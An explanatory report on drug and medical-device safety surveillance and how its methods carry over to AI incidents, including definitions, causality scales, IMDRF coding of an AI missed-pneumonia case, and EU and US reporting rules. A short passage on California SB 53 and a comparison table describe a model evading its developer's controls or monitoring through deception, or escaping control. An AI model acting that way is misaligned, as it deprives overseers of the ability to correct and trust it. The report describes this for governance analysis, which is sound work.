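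Nine outside experts on suicide rated the events, and three of them judged each event independently. All three agreed on 366 events (86%), two of the three agreed on another 59, and all three differed on the remaining two. The raters settled all 61 disagreements by discussion. Any event they could not agree on would have counted as indeterminate.

The FDA also tested whether the rules worked without suicide experts. Two paediatricians, a pharmacist and a psychiatrist from its own staff took the same training and rated 15% of the events, a sample weighted towards difficult cases. They agreed with the panel on 89% of the events they rated.

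Counting one event per patient, the panel found 26 possibly suicidal cases that the companies had missed and removed 12 of the companies' 114, for a total of 128. One of the missed cases was that of an 11-year-old boy who had held a knife to his wrist and threatened to harm himself. The company had labelled this "exacerbation of major depressive disorder", and the researchers found it only because he had gone to hospital, which made the event count as serious. The panel counted far fewer suicide attempts than the companies, 34 against 78, because many of the events the companies had called attempts were not.

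In its main analysis, the FDA counted attempts, preparatory acts and ideation. It then repeated the calculation with the indeterminate cases added, as a worst-case check. The new classification gave a lower and more precise estimate of the risk in depressed children than the FDA's earlier estimates from company labels. Even so, about 4% of the children on antidepressants had a suicidal event, compared with 2% on placebo, though none died by suicide.

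In 2004, the FDA required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, for antidepressants. Under the warning, doctors can still prescribe the drugs to children but should watch for suicidality and unusual changes in behaviour, according to *CNS Clinical Trials*, a National Academies summary. *The Revised Warning for Antidepressants and Suicidality* (2007) reports that the FDA's advisers voted six to two in December 2006 to extend the warning to young adults.

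The panel could classify only what the trial investigators had written down, and the trials had not systematically asked patients about suicidal thoughts. Patients with side effects see the trial staff more often, so they have more chances to mention such thoughts, and patients who are getting better may talk about them for the first time. Either effect could raise the count in the drug group even if the drug did not cause suicidal thoughts, and blinding the panel afterwards cannot correct for this.

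The remedy is to ask every participant the same questions during the trial, and the Columbia researchers developed a rating scale to do this. By 2010, the FDA was recommending that all trials in psychiatric populations use an instrument whose answers fit the C-CASA categories, according to *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments*.

Keeping the categories separate also lets later researchers regroup them. *Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor*, a study of emergency patients in Australia, used a narrow definition of a suicide attempt and a broad one that included preparatory acts.

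### Whether the medicine caused it

The FDA could estimate the effect of antidepressants by comparing the drug and placebo groups, without deciding what had caused any one child's behaviour. A spontaneous report has no placebo group, so experts judge how likely it is that the medicine caused the event in that case, which is called a causality assessment.

One common method is the WHO-UMC system, named after the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. The assessor reads the case and chooses one of six categories:

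| Category | What the assessor needs to find |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, and plausible improvement after stopping the drug; the event is a specific, recognised condition or drug effect and, if necessary, returned on restarting |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, and reasonable improvement after stopping; no restart needed |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could explain the event; information on stopping may be missing |
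| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and another plausible explanation |
| Conditional | Too little evidence for now, with more needed or already under examination |
| Unassessable | Missing or contradictory information that nobody can supplement |

The Naranjo score, published in 1981, replaces the overall judgement with ten questions. Each answer has a score, and "unknown" always scores zero. A total of 9 or more means a definite reaction, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful.

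*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case that shows how the score works. A 50-year-old man developed hives on the day he took ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic. He stopped taking it, received a steroid and recovered within a day. He was also taking paracetamol, and the report did not give the reason for the antibiotic. The last column of the table adds an invented detail, that he later took ciprofloxacin again and the hives came back.

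| Question | Yes | No | Actual case | With restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
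| Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | ? | ? |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it get worse at a higher dose or better at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
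| **Total without the fifth question** | | | **4** | **6** |

The grade in the actual case depends on the fifth question. Paracetamol can cause hives, and so can an infection, which is the usual reason for taking an antibiotic. An assessor who thinks either could explain the hives subtracts one point, for a total of 3, and grades the reaction possible. An assessor who rules both out adds two points, for a total of 6, and grades it probable. The same disagreement would lead to the same two grades in the WHO-UMC system.

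With the restart, the totals are 5 and 8, so both assessors call the reaction probable. Restarting a drug therefore provides very valuable evidence, but doctors seldom do it deliberately after a worrying reaction because the next one could be worse, so most assessments rely on judgements like the one about paracetamol.

Assessors often disagree. Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, had four people apply ten methods to 44 drug-event pairs from a Brazilian hospital. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. No method scored above 0.36, the kappa for the WHO-UMC system, and Naranjo scored 0.20. Answering fixed questions did not make the assessors more consistent, probably because the questions require judgement.

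Varallo and colleagues conclude that the WHO-UMC system is the most consistent method for hospitals, but their evidence is weak. The 95% interval for agreement runs from 0.10 to 0.53 for WHO-UMC and from 0.08 to 0.39 for Naranjo, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Also, three of the four assessors were pharmacy students with 12 hours of training, and more experienced assessors might agree more often.

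Different methods can also give different grades for the same case. Varallo and colleagues cite several studies that found large variation between methods, and one from an intensive care unit in which three methods agreed strongly. That study had only one assessor, and intensive care records are unusually complete.

In the FDA's audit of the Columbia ratings, kappa was 0.84. The raters had detailed narratives and rules written for one subject. They also had to judge what a patient did, which a good record can show. It is harder to judge whether a drug caused an event, because no record can show what would have happened to the same patient without the drug.

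### Help from software

The regional drug safety centre in Porto, Portugal, has used software for causality assessment since 2018. The software uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked facts about a case, such as whether the event improved after the patient stopped the drug. It calculates which grade an expert would probably choose from the probabilities attached to the links. The centre uses the software for preliminary assessments and when experts are busy. Algarvio and colleagues report that it has cut processing times from days to hours.

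For the man with hives, the network gave an 83% probability that an expert would grade the case as "probable". That figure is a prediction of the expert's grade, not the probability that ciprofloxacin caused the hives. If the experts share a bias, the network will reproduce it.

Algarvio and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 71.4% for the top grade and 87.3% for the grade below. They add that the network's mistakes were always cautious, one grade lower than the expert's. These statements conflict if "positive predictive value" has its usual meaning, because experts would then have given a lower grade to 28.6% of the cases that the network put in the top grade. The figures may instead be the share of the experts' grades that the network reproduced. The centre had also not updated the network since 2018, so its training included none of the many COVID-19 vaccine reports.

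Research on other kinds of AI for this task is growing quickly. Ohta, Ota and Ohta (2026), in *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, found no earlier review devoted to the subject when they planned theirs. Their preliminary search produced 196 articles that seemed worth reading in full. They distinguish software that extracts relevant evidence, such as dates and what happened when the drug was restarted, from software that assigns the grade. Extraction looks like the safer use because a person can check a date against the original text, while a grade is harder to check when trained people often disagree about it.

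### Whether to act

In the European Union, the judgement about action belongs mainly to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), a committee of the EMA. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out the steps before the committee makes a recommendation:

1. **Detection.** Regulators and companies look for signals in case reports, studies and the scientific literature.
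2. **Validation.** Whoever found the signal checks whether the evidence justifies further analysis.
3. **Confirmation.** The PRAC rapporteur for the medicine, or the country that leads its monitoring, decides within 30 days whether the committee should discuss the signal.
4. **Analysis and prioritisation.** The committee decides whether the signal needs a full assessment, and how urgently.
5. **Assessment.** The committee evaluates all the available evidence and decides whether regulators need to act.

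The names of the steps can be misleading. A "validated" or "confirmed" signal deserves further investigation, but the medicine may still turn out to be harmless.

During validation, the reviewer counts the cases after removing duplicates and looks for those where the timing is plausible, the reaction improved when the patient stopped the drug and returned when they restarted it, and no other cause is likely. The reviewer considers cases coded under related MedDRA terms, whether the reaction is reported disproportionately often with the drug, and whether there is a plausible biological mechanism. The decision also depends on how serious the reaction is and whether the drug's label already mentions it.

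If the committee needs more data, the company usually has two months to supply them, and the committee takes another 60 days to assess them, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026). The committee can then recommend routine monitoring, a new study, a label change, a letter to doctors or a formal EU review. For medicines with an EU-wide licence, another EMA committee must endorse any regulatory action.

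The EMA's staff review signals for medicines with an EU-wide licence. In 2025, they examined 1,201 potential signals, each a pairing of a medicine with an event:

| Result by the end of 2025 | Potential signals |
|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 894 (74%) |
| Under continued monitoring | 99 (8%) |
| Still under review | 175 (15%) |
| Assessed by the PRAC | 33 (3%) |

National regulators contributed another 27, so the committee assessed 60 signals that year. By the end of December, it had recommended label changes for 26, found routine monitoring sufficient for 12 and sent one to a formal EU review. The other 21 were still open.

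Two-thirds of the 39 signals with an outcome led to a label change. The early steps evidently pass on many signals that the committee finds convincing. But the figures don't show how many of the 894 closed signals were real harms that had too little evidence behind them, and such mistakes would be hard to find.

The committee also took stronger action when the danger was greater. It had the label of afatinib, a cancer drug, changed to mention eyelash growth. For clozapine, an antipsychotic that can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, it recommended a letter to doctors as well as a label change. The formal review concerned a live chikungunya vaccine, after elderly people had adverse events that required hospital care. A causality grade alone could not have determined these responses, because it measures only how likely it is that a product caused an event, not how much harm the event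 could do.

Companies contributed very little through the separate route the EU had created for them. From February 2018 to December 2025, they sent regulators 61 standalone notifications of signals from EudraVigilance. The European Medicines Agency reports that 13 were valid and only one reached the committee. These figures may understate what companies found, since they could also apply directly for a label change or discuss a signal in a periodic safety report. The EU dropped the requirement for standalone notifications in 2025, but companies must still monitor EudraVigilance.

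### When experts write a strict definition

Reviewers validating a signal also check whether the cases match an internationally agreed case definition, if one exists. For vaccines, these definitions often come from the Brighton Collaboration, an international network of vaccine safety experts. Experts need a strict definition when a decision depends on counting a condition the same way everywhere, but neither doctors' diagnoses nor dictionary terms reliably distinguish it from similar conditions.

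This happened in 2021, when a few people developed blood clots with a low platelet count after the AstraZeneca or Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. Platelets help blood to clot, so the combination is unusual. But clots alone are common, and many illnesses lower the platelet count. If one country had counted every clot after vaccination and another only clots with low platelets, nobody could have compared their rates.

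The Brighton Collaboration's interim definition required a new platelet count below 150 billion per litre and no recent treatment with heparin, a drug that can cause the same combination. The level of certainty then depended on the evidence for the clot:

| Level | Evidence for the clot |
|---|---|
| 1 | A suitable scan, surgery or a tissue examination confirms it |
| 2 | The symptoms fit, and a less conclusive test supports them, such as a raised level of D-dimer, a substance released when clots break down |
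| 3 | Only the symptoms fit |

Suppose three vaccinated patients all have low platelets. A scan shows a clot in a vein of the first patient's brain, so that case is level 1. The second has a swollen, painful leg and a raised D-dimer but no scan, so that case is level 2. The third has chest pain and breathlessness that suggest a clot in the lung but dies before being tested for one, so that case is level 3. The levels measure how sure the experts are that the condition occurred, not how severe it was or how likely it is that the vaccine caused it.

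An investigator can count all three levels when searching for possible cases and only level 1 when a false case would do more damage than a missed one. The FDA had a similar choice with the C-CASA categories when it ran its main analysis and its worst-case check.

The definition was also deliberately narrow. A patient with a clot on a scan and a normal platelet count did not meet it at any level, however ill they were. This reduced false positives, but it could exclude a true case if nobody measured the platelets at the right time.

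The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) classified cases differently, mainly by the site of the clot. If the clot was in a common place, such as the leg or lung, the CDC also required a positive test for a particular antibody.

Experts can revise a definition like this as they learn more about the illness, without changing the original reports. The report on the patient with the normal platelet count stays in the database under the MedDRA term for the clot, where an analyst with a different question can find it.

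## Medical device codes that already cover AI failures

A MedDRA term for a blood clot describes what happened to the patient, and another field in the report names the suspected product. This is enough for most drugs, because a tablet that causes a clot usually hasn't malfunctioned. With software, the malfunction may be the most important part of the report. If a program fails to detect pneumonia on an X-ray, the patient has pneumonia, and a code for pneumonia doesn't show that software was involved.

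Device regulators code the malfunction and the injury separately. They use the adverse event terminology of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The consultancy Emergo by UL reports that all the forum's members except China and Russia have fully implemented it. The terminology covers all kinds of devices, from hip implants to wheelchairs, and has included terms for AI since 2022.

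### Seven sets of codes

IMDRF (2026) published a guide for coders in February, *Considerations for the selection of IMDRF Adverse Event Terminology*. Under the guide, every report should include at least one code from each of seven sets. The last column of the table shows the codes for one of the guide's examples, a balloon catheter that would not deflate during surgery until the surgeon pierced it with a wire.

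| Code set | Question for the coder | Catheter example |
|---|---|---|
| A: Device problem | What problem did people observe with the device? | *Failure to Deflate* |
| G: Component | Which part was involved? | *Balloon* |
| E: Clinical signs, symptoms or conditions | What symptoms or illness did the person have as a result? | *No Clinical Signs, Symptoms or Conditions* |
| F: Health impact | What were the consequences for the person, including extra treatment? | *Modified Surgical Procedure*; *Prolonged Surgery* |
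| B: Type of investigation | How did the manufacturer investigate? | *Testing of Device from Same Lot/Batch Retained by Manufacturer* |
| C: Findings | What did the investigation find? | *Inadequate Physicochemical Properties* |
| D: Conclusion | What was the root cause? | *Manufacturing Deficiency* |

Set E mostly matches a subset of MedDRA, so device and drug regulators can describe a patient's illness in similar terms. IMDRF terms are arranged in up to three levels, and an IMDRF code, unlike a MedDRA code, shows its term's place in that hierarchy. For example, *False Negative Result* is A090803, under A0908, the code for incorrect or imprecise results. IMDRF tells coders to read a term's written definition before choosing it.

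Each set has codes for missing information, so a manufacturer that knows only the name of the device can still submit a fully coded report, and an analyst can tell an unknown cause from a field left blank by mistake. As the investigation proceeds, the manufacturer sends follow-up reports with corrected codes, but the device problem codes must still describe what people observed at the time.

These rules are easy to get wrong. In the guide's own example of a powered wheelchair that rolled into traffic, the findings row contains a conclusion code, and the example has no findings code.

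### Counting malfunctions separately from injuries

Suppose an AI system misses pneumonia in 40 patients, and radiologists catch 38 of the errors before they affect care. If the reports had only injury codes, an analyst would find two patients whose pneumonia got worse, which is common. With a separate code for the device problem, the analyst would find all 40 false negatives, if someone reported them. For the 38 harmless errors, the coder adds codes for no symptoms and no health consequences.

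The two kinds of code also need different evidence. Hospital staff can check whether the software flagged an image, but it is much harder to show that a delay made a patient worse. IMDRF tells coders not to record a health effect unless they can confirm that it is related to the device. In drug safety, coders record the event first and leave the question of cause for later.

The IMDRF rule keeps coincidences out of the data, but it could also exclude many real harms from AI. An elderly patient with lung disease might have needed intensive care even with prompt treatment, so a strict coder might record only the false negative and leave out the deterioration. Analysts then couldn't compare such cases to see whether deterioration was more common than expected.

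### A missed pneumonia, code by code

The last of the guide's 20 examples concerns software that reads chest X-rays and flags suspected pneumonia so that staff review those images first. It failed to flag the X-ray of a 73-year-old patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Diagnosis and treatment came late, and the patient deteriorated and went into intensive care.

The manufacturer found that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The software had mistaken patterns common in COPD for normal variation. The problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions.

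| Set | Codes | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| A | A090803 *False Negative Result* | The software missed the pneumonia |
| G | G02008 *Computer Software* | The part involved |
| B | B15 *Analysis of Information Provided by User/Third Party*; B24 *Event History Log Review* | The manufacturer examined information from the hospital and data from the device |
| C | C1010 *Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified* | The software misread patterns common in COPD |
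| D | D19 *Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process* | The training data under-represented such patients |
| E | E0733 *Pneumonia* | The patient's pneumonia symptoms got worse |
| F | F04 *Delay to Diagnosis*; F05 *Delay to Treatment/Therapy*; F13 *Misdiagnosis/Misclassification*; F07 *Exacerbation of Existing Condition*; F30 *Disease Progression* | The consequences for the patient |

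Together, the 12 codes connect a fault in training to a missed diagnosis, a delay and a sicker patient. On its own, the pneumonia code would make it look as if the software had caused the disease. It also fits awkwardly with IMDRF's rule against coding conditions that existed before the event. The other codes make clear that the patient got worse after a delay, so an analyst has to read sets E and F together.

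The codes don't show that AI was at fault until the investigation is complete. A laboratory test that misses a disease can have the same A code as an AI device that misses one, and ordinary software has the same G code as AI software. Sets C and D contain only placeholders until the manufacturer reaches a conclusion. If the manufacturer never traces the error to training or validation, a search for the two AI terms will not find the case.

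Those two terms also reveal little about the fault. Too few elderly patients in the training data, wrongly labelled images and careless testing would all be coded as C1010 and D19. IMDRF keeps the conclusion codes broad on purpose and expects the details in the report's text. That is reasonable for a loose nozzle in a factory, which matters mainly to one manufacturer. But under-representation of a patient group could affect many AI products, and an analyst would have to read every narrative to count such cases.

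None of the 12 codes records the update, although it is probably the most useful clue for other hospitals. The version number belongs in a separate field, as a patient's age does in a drug report, but the codes omit the fact that improving the software at one task made it worse at another. This could matter for many products. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis that found 44.9% of the radiology AI devices it studied had received software updates.

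The codes also omit the admission to intensive care and what the hospital's staff did. The software only decided which images to review first, so someone should still have read this one. Neither the codes nor the narrative shows when anyone did, or whether a radiologist also missed the pneumonia.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing clinical AI failures, has fields for many of these details. Investigators record the approved and actual use, the exact version and settings, whether logs were available, and whether existing monitoring should have detected the problem. Most of these facts describe the circumstances rather than the harm, so they fit better in separate fields than in thousands of extra dictionary terms.

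### The 2026 revision

The terminology changes once a year. Change requests are due by 1 September, and a working group of regulators and the WHO publishes the results the following March. Only national authorities and stakeholder organisations may submit requests, according to IMDRF's *Adverse Events Terminology* page. A doctor who notices a new kind of AI failure in October 2026 must therefore persuade one of them to propose a term, and on the normal schedule the term could not appear before March 2028.

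For the 2026 release, the group received 380 requests and accepted 128 changes, according to IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update*. The resulting rate of 34% probably isn't comparable with the 76% to 80% acceptance rates in the two MedDRA releases described earlier, because the 128 seems to be a count of terms, and one request can affect several. The 128 also leaves out 85 modified terms in set E and two retired terms in set D, which appear in IMDRF's release notes. With those, the release changed 215 terms.

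Forty of the 215 were new, and 28 of those describe symptoms or conditions. None of the 40 is under the headings for software problems or AI training. The two AI terms date from the 2022 release, according to notes from the Japanese regulator, PMDA. The releases described in IMDRF (2023) and IMDRF (2024) added nothing under those headings either. The 2025 release did add code B29, which PMDA also lists, for cases where the manufacturer cannot obtain the software or log data it needs. B29 will often be useful for AI, though it applies to any device that stores data.

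The 2026 release also modified A11, the general heading for software problems. An older definition, in the *Computer Software Problem* entry of the French health terms catalogue CISMeF, mentions programs, codes and software systems but not AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes A11 as covering "written programs or AI systems". Even if A11 covers both, an analyst cannot use it to tell a machine learning failure from an ordinary bug.

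IMDRF worked with the MSSO to build a new mapping from the top two levels of device problem codes to MedDRA. *False Negative Result* is at the third level, so anyone converting the pneumonia report has to use the broader term for incorrect results. That term also covers false positives, so the converted code no longer shows whether the software missed a disease or raised a false alarm.

IMDRF's log of requests shows who asked for what, unlike MedDRA's published totals. In *IMDRF Updates Terminologies for Categorized Adverse Event Reporting* (Boldrick and Pugh, 2025), two consultants used the log to compare the 140 requests for the 2025 release. Slightly more than half came from regulators, and IMDRF rejected industry's requests disproportionately often. This could reflect bias against industry, but companies may also ask for more detail than regulators need. IMDRF advises companies to create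 their own narrower terms and report the broader official term that each one falls under.

### AI devices in the FDA's reports

The FDA collects device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Because most codes don't identify AI, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* found reports about AI devices by searching for the names of the devices and their manufacturers, then sorted the results into the 27 top-level categories of device problem. This method works only for products already listed as AI.

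*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found 489 adverse event reports:

| Type of report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 458 | 94% |
| Injury | 30 | 6% |
| Death | 1 | 0.2% |

All 489 reports concerned just 36 devices. The other 655 are not necessarily safer, since hospitals may seldom use them or may not notice their errors. A surgeon can easily see that a catheter has broken, but a doctor treating pneumonia that was diagnosed late may have no reason to suspect that software failed to flag it earlier. The study also found that manufacturers had reported no bias assessment for 631 of the 691 devices (91%). Such an assessment might have revealed the problem with elderly COPD patients before the software reached a hospital.

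*From model failure to system harm* summarises another analysis, which covered 266 reports on machine-learning devices. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% described effects on the delivery of care, and 4% described near misses. The remaining reports, about 71% if the categories don't overlap, may still be informative, because a malfunction that hurt nobody can reveal a fault that could hurt someone later. But the percentages don't show how many reports had enough detail to establish what the AI did wrong.

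As with drug reports, neither set of device reports can provide a rate of harm.

### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021, Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare, by analogy with pharmacovigilance. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues developed the idea in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024), which describes five pharmacovigilance practices that people monitoring AI could adopt.

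| Practice | In drug safety | Proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies of larger and more varied populations than those in trials | Tests at other hospitals and at later dates, and studies of how the system affects staff and patients |
| Case reporting | Reports from patients, professionals and companies | Reports of an "adverse AI-system reaction", including the version, the work environment and the sequence of events |
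| Standardisation | MedDRA and common formats for reports | Common descriptions of data and models |
| Causality assessment | Stopping the drug, and sometimes restarting it | Reproducing the error and testing which part of the system caused it |
| Informing users | Product information that lists reactions by frequency and seriousness | A similar document for each AI system, and a public database of known adverse events |

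Causality assessment may work better for software than for drugs, because an engineer can run the same X-ray through versions 2.2 and 2.3 as often as necessary without endangering anyone. The engineer needs the original image and a working copy of both versions. These tests can explain only the software's error, and whether the delay put the patient in intensive care is still an uncertain medical judgement.

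Standardisation is the weakest part of the proposal. Balendran and colleagues cite MedDRA as the example to follow from drug safety, but their version for AI focuses on inputs. They want hospitals to describe scanners, data quality, labelling methods and patient populations consistently, and developers to do the same for model specifications, training and evaluation. These details would help an engineer reproduce a failure, but they wouldn't help an analyst decide whether "missed pneumonia" at one hospital and "delayed chest diagnosis" at another should be counted together.

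The other parts of the proposal depend on such a vocabulary. Balendran and colleagues want each AI system to have a table of known adverse events and their frequency, like a drug's, where "common" means at least 1 in 100 but fewer than 1 in 10. Nobody can compile that table until reporters or coders use the same name for the same event. IMDRF's terms for symptoms and health impacts, which predate the article, could supply those names for injuries to patients.

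Balendran and colleagues suggest that their ideas also apply outside healthcare, but IMDRF's codes would be of limited use there. The device problem codes might describe a facial recognition system that matched the wrong person. If that person was then arrested, the health codes could record any injury but not the arrest itself.

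## How AI incidents are defined and classified today

Organisations that track all kinds of AI incidents need definitions that cover wrongful arrests, lost money and violated rights as well as injuries. They have written several, which don't all cover the same events.

### Which definitions cover the Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a useful test. The Dutch Tax Authority used a risk prediction system to look for welfare fraud, and in 2018 journalists discovered that it had led to false accusations against thousands of families. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) explains that the system treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so it disproportionately flagged immigrant families. The authority stopped the families' benefits, which put thousands of households into debt. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident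 Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) adds that many children went into foster care and that the Dutch government resigned.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published a broad definition in 2024. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote it in full. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

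- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The scandal fits the third item. The OECD sets no minimum severity, so a much smaller case of discrimination would count too.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" in similar terms but with higher thresholds. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, under which harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. Infringements of EU law on fundamental rights have no such threshold, so the scandal would probably count.

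California's SB 53 addresses different dangers. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
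- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The Dutch system was not a frontier model, so neither state's law would cover a similar scandal.

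Two public databases have their own definitions. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The AIAAIC Repository, which covers AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies, defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. The table compares all six definitions. Its last column covers a hypothetical case in which a frontier model deceives its developer, as in the fourth item of California's list, but nobody is hurt.

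| Definition | Dutch benefits scandal | Deception without injury |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident | Yes | No; at most a "hazard" |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Probably | No |
| California SB 53: critical safety incident | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act: critical safety incident | No | Yes |
| AIID: AI incident | Yes | Perhaps, as a near harm or an "issue" |
| AIAAIC: AI incident | Doubtful, since it lasted for years | Only if it became public and led to some disruption or crisis |

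A count of "incidents" under California's law and a count under the EU's could therefore have almost no events in common.

These definitions are all narrower than drug safety's definition of an adverse event, which doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the medicine. Even the AIID's definition requires that somebody has implicated an AI system. This requirement excludes many coincidences, but it also excludes harms that nobody has linked to AI, so analysts can't find them in the records later.

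### When a provider must report to the EU

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company or authority that developed it, to report incidents. High-risk systems include those that help public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. A tax authority that built such a system for its own use would be the provider, so it would have to report its own incidents.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines run from the day it learns of the incident:

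| Type of incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. For comparison, California's deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

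The start date of the EU duty is harder to establish. Article 73, which sets out the duty, has applied since 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's online tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* nevertheless treats the reporting duty as already applying to AI in such products. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so there is nothing to report.

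Older systems may have even longer. The Act will cover most high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that has used an unfair fraud detection system for years might not have to report the harm under the Act until then.

Some incidents are reported mainly to other regulators. Under the AI Act, providers of AI in medical devices report only infringements of fundamental rights, so the missed pneumonia in IMDRF's example would normally be reported only to the device regulator. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes a similar limit for financial services, where a discriminatory loan decision would have to be reported under the AI Act but an ordinary computer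 failure would not.

Providers usually report an incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Providers of those systems report incidents to the AI Office instead.

### What the report forms ask for

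The OECD followed its definition with a common reporting framework in 2025. The framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident, and the OECD intends it as a global benchmark. The European Commission (2025) wrote in its draft guidance on Article 73 that it wanted to align EU reporting with this framework "wherever possible".

The Commission published that guidance, together with a draft reporting template, in September 2025, nearly two months after the Act's deadline. It invited comments until 7 November. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, another law firm's summary, describes a five-section form that begins with administrative information and details of the system. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the AI Office. The Commission has published a separate template for them, according to act legal's *Serious incident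 reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The Act requires the Commission to review its guidance regularly, but neither the Act nor the consultation gives users a standing process like MedDRA's for requesting changes. The forms require every provider to describe the harm, but unlike a dictionary, they don't standardize the wording, so two providers can describe the same harm differently. Someone then has to decide whether "benefits wrongly stopped" and "unlawful recovery of payments" should be counted together.

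### Schemes for harms and schemes for causes

Several classification schemes, which their makers call taxonomies, could help with that decision. Some describe the harm and others describe what caused it.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, developed one of the main schemes for classifying AI harm. It defines an AI harm by four elements: an entity that experienced a harm or a potential harm, the harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The link is direct if the harm would not have happened had the system behaved differently. The crash of a driverless train into a wall in Delhi in 2017 does not qualify, because it was caused by staff failing to apply the brakes after maintenance.

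CSET then separates tangible harms, which an observer can verify, from intangible ones. A broken arm or lost income is tangible, while discrimination or a loss of trust is intangible. It also distinguishes harms that happened from those that could have. Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light:

- If it hits a pedestrian, this is a harm event.
- If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, it is a near miss.
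- If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone later.

The AIAAIC Repository's scheme has nine broad types of harm, such as *Psychological*, *Reputational* and *Environmental*, which divide into 69 specific harms. An annotator can assign as many harms to an incident as necessary and labels each one as actual or potential (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, 2024). A harm is labelled actual only if the sources explicitly state that it occurred.

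The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from published sources, has a domain taxonomy that covers seven domains, including discrimination and misinformation. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, points out that the taxonomy's categories are types of risk and that none covers physical injury, financial loss or property damage. An analyst could not use it to find incidents in which someone died, so Sidhu and colleagues are only partly right to class it with the harm schemes.

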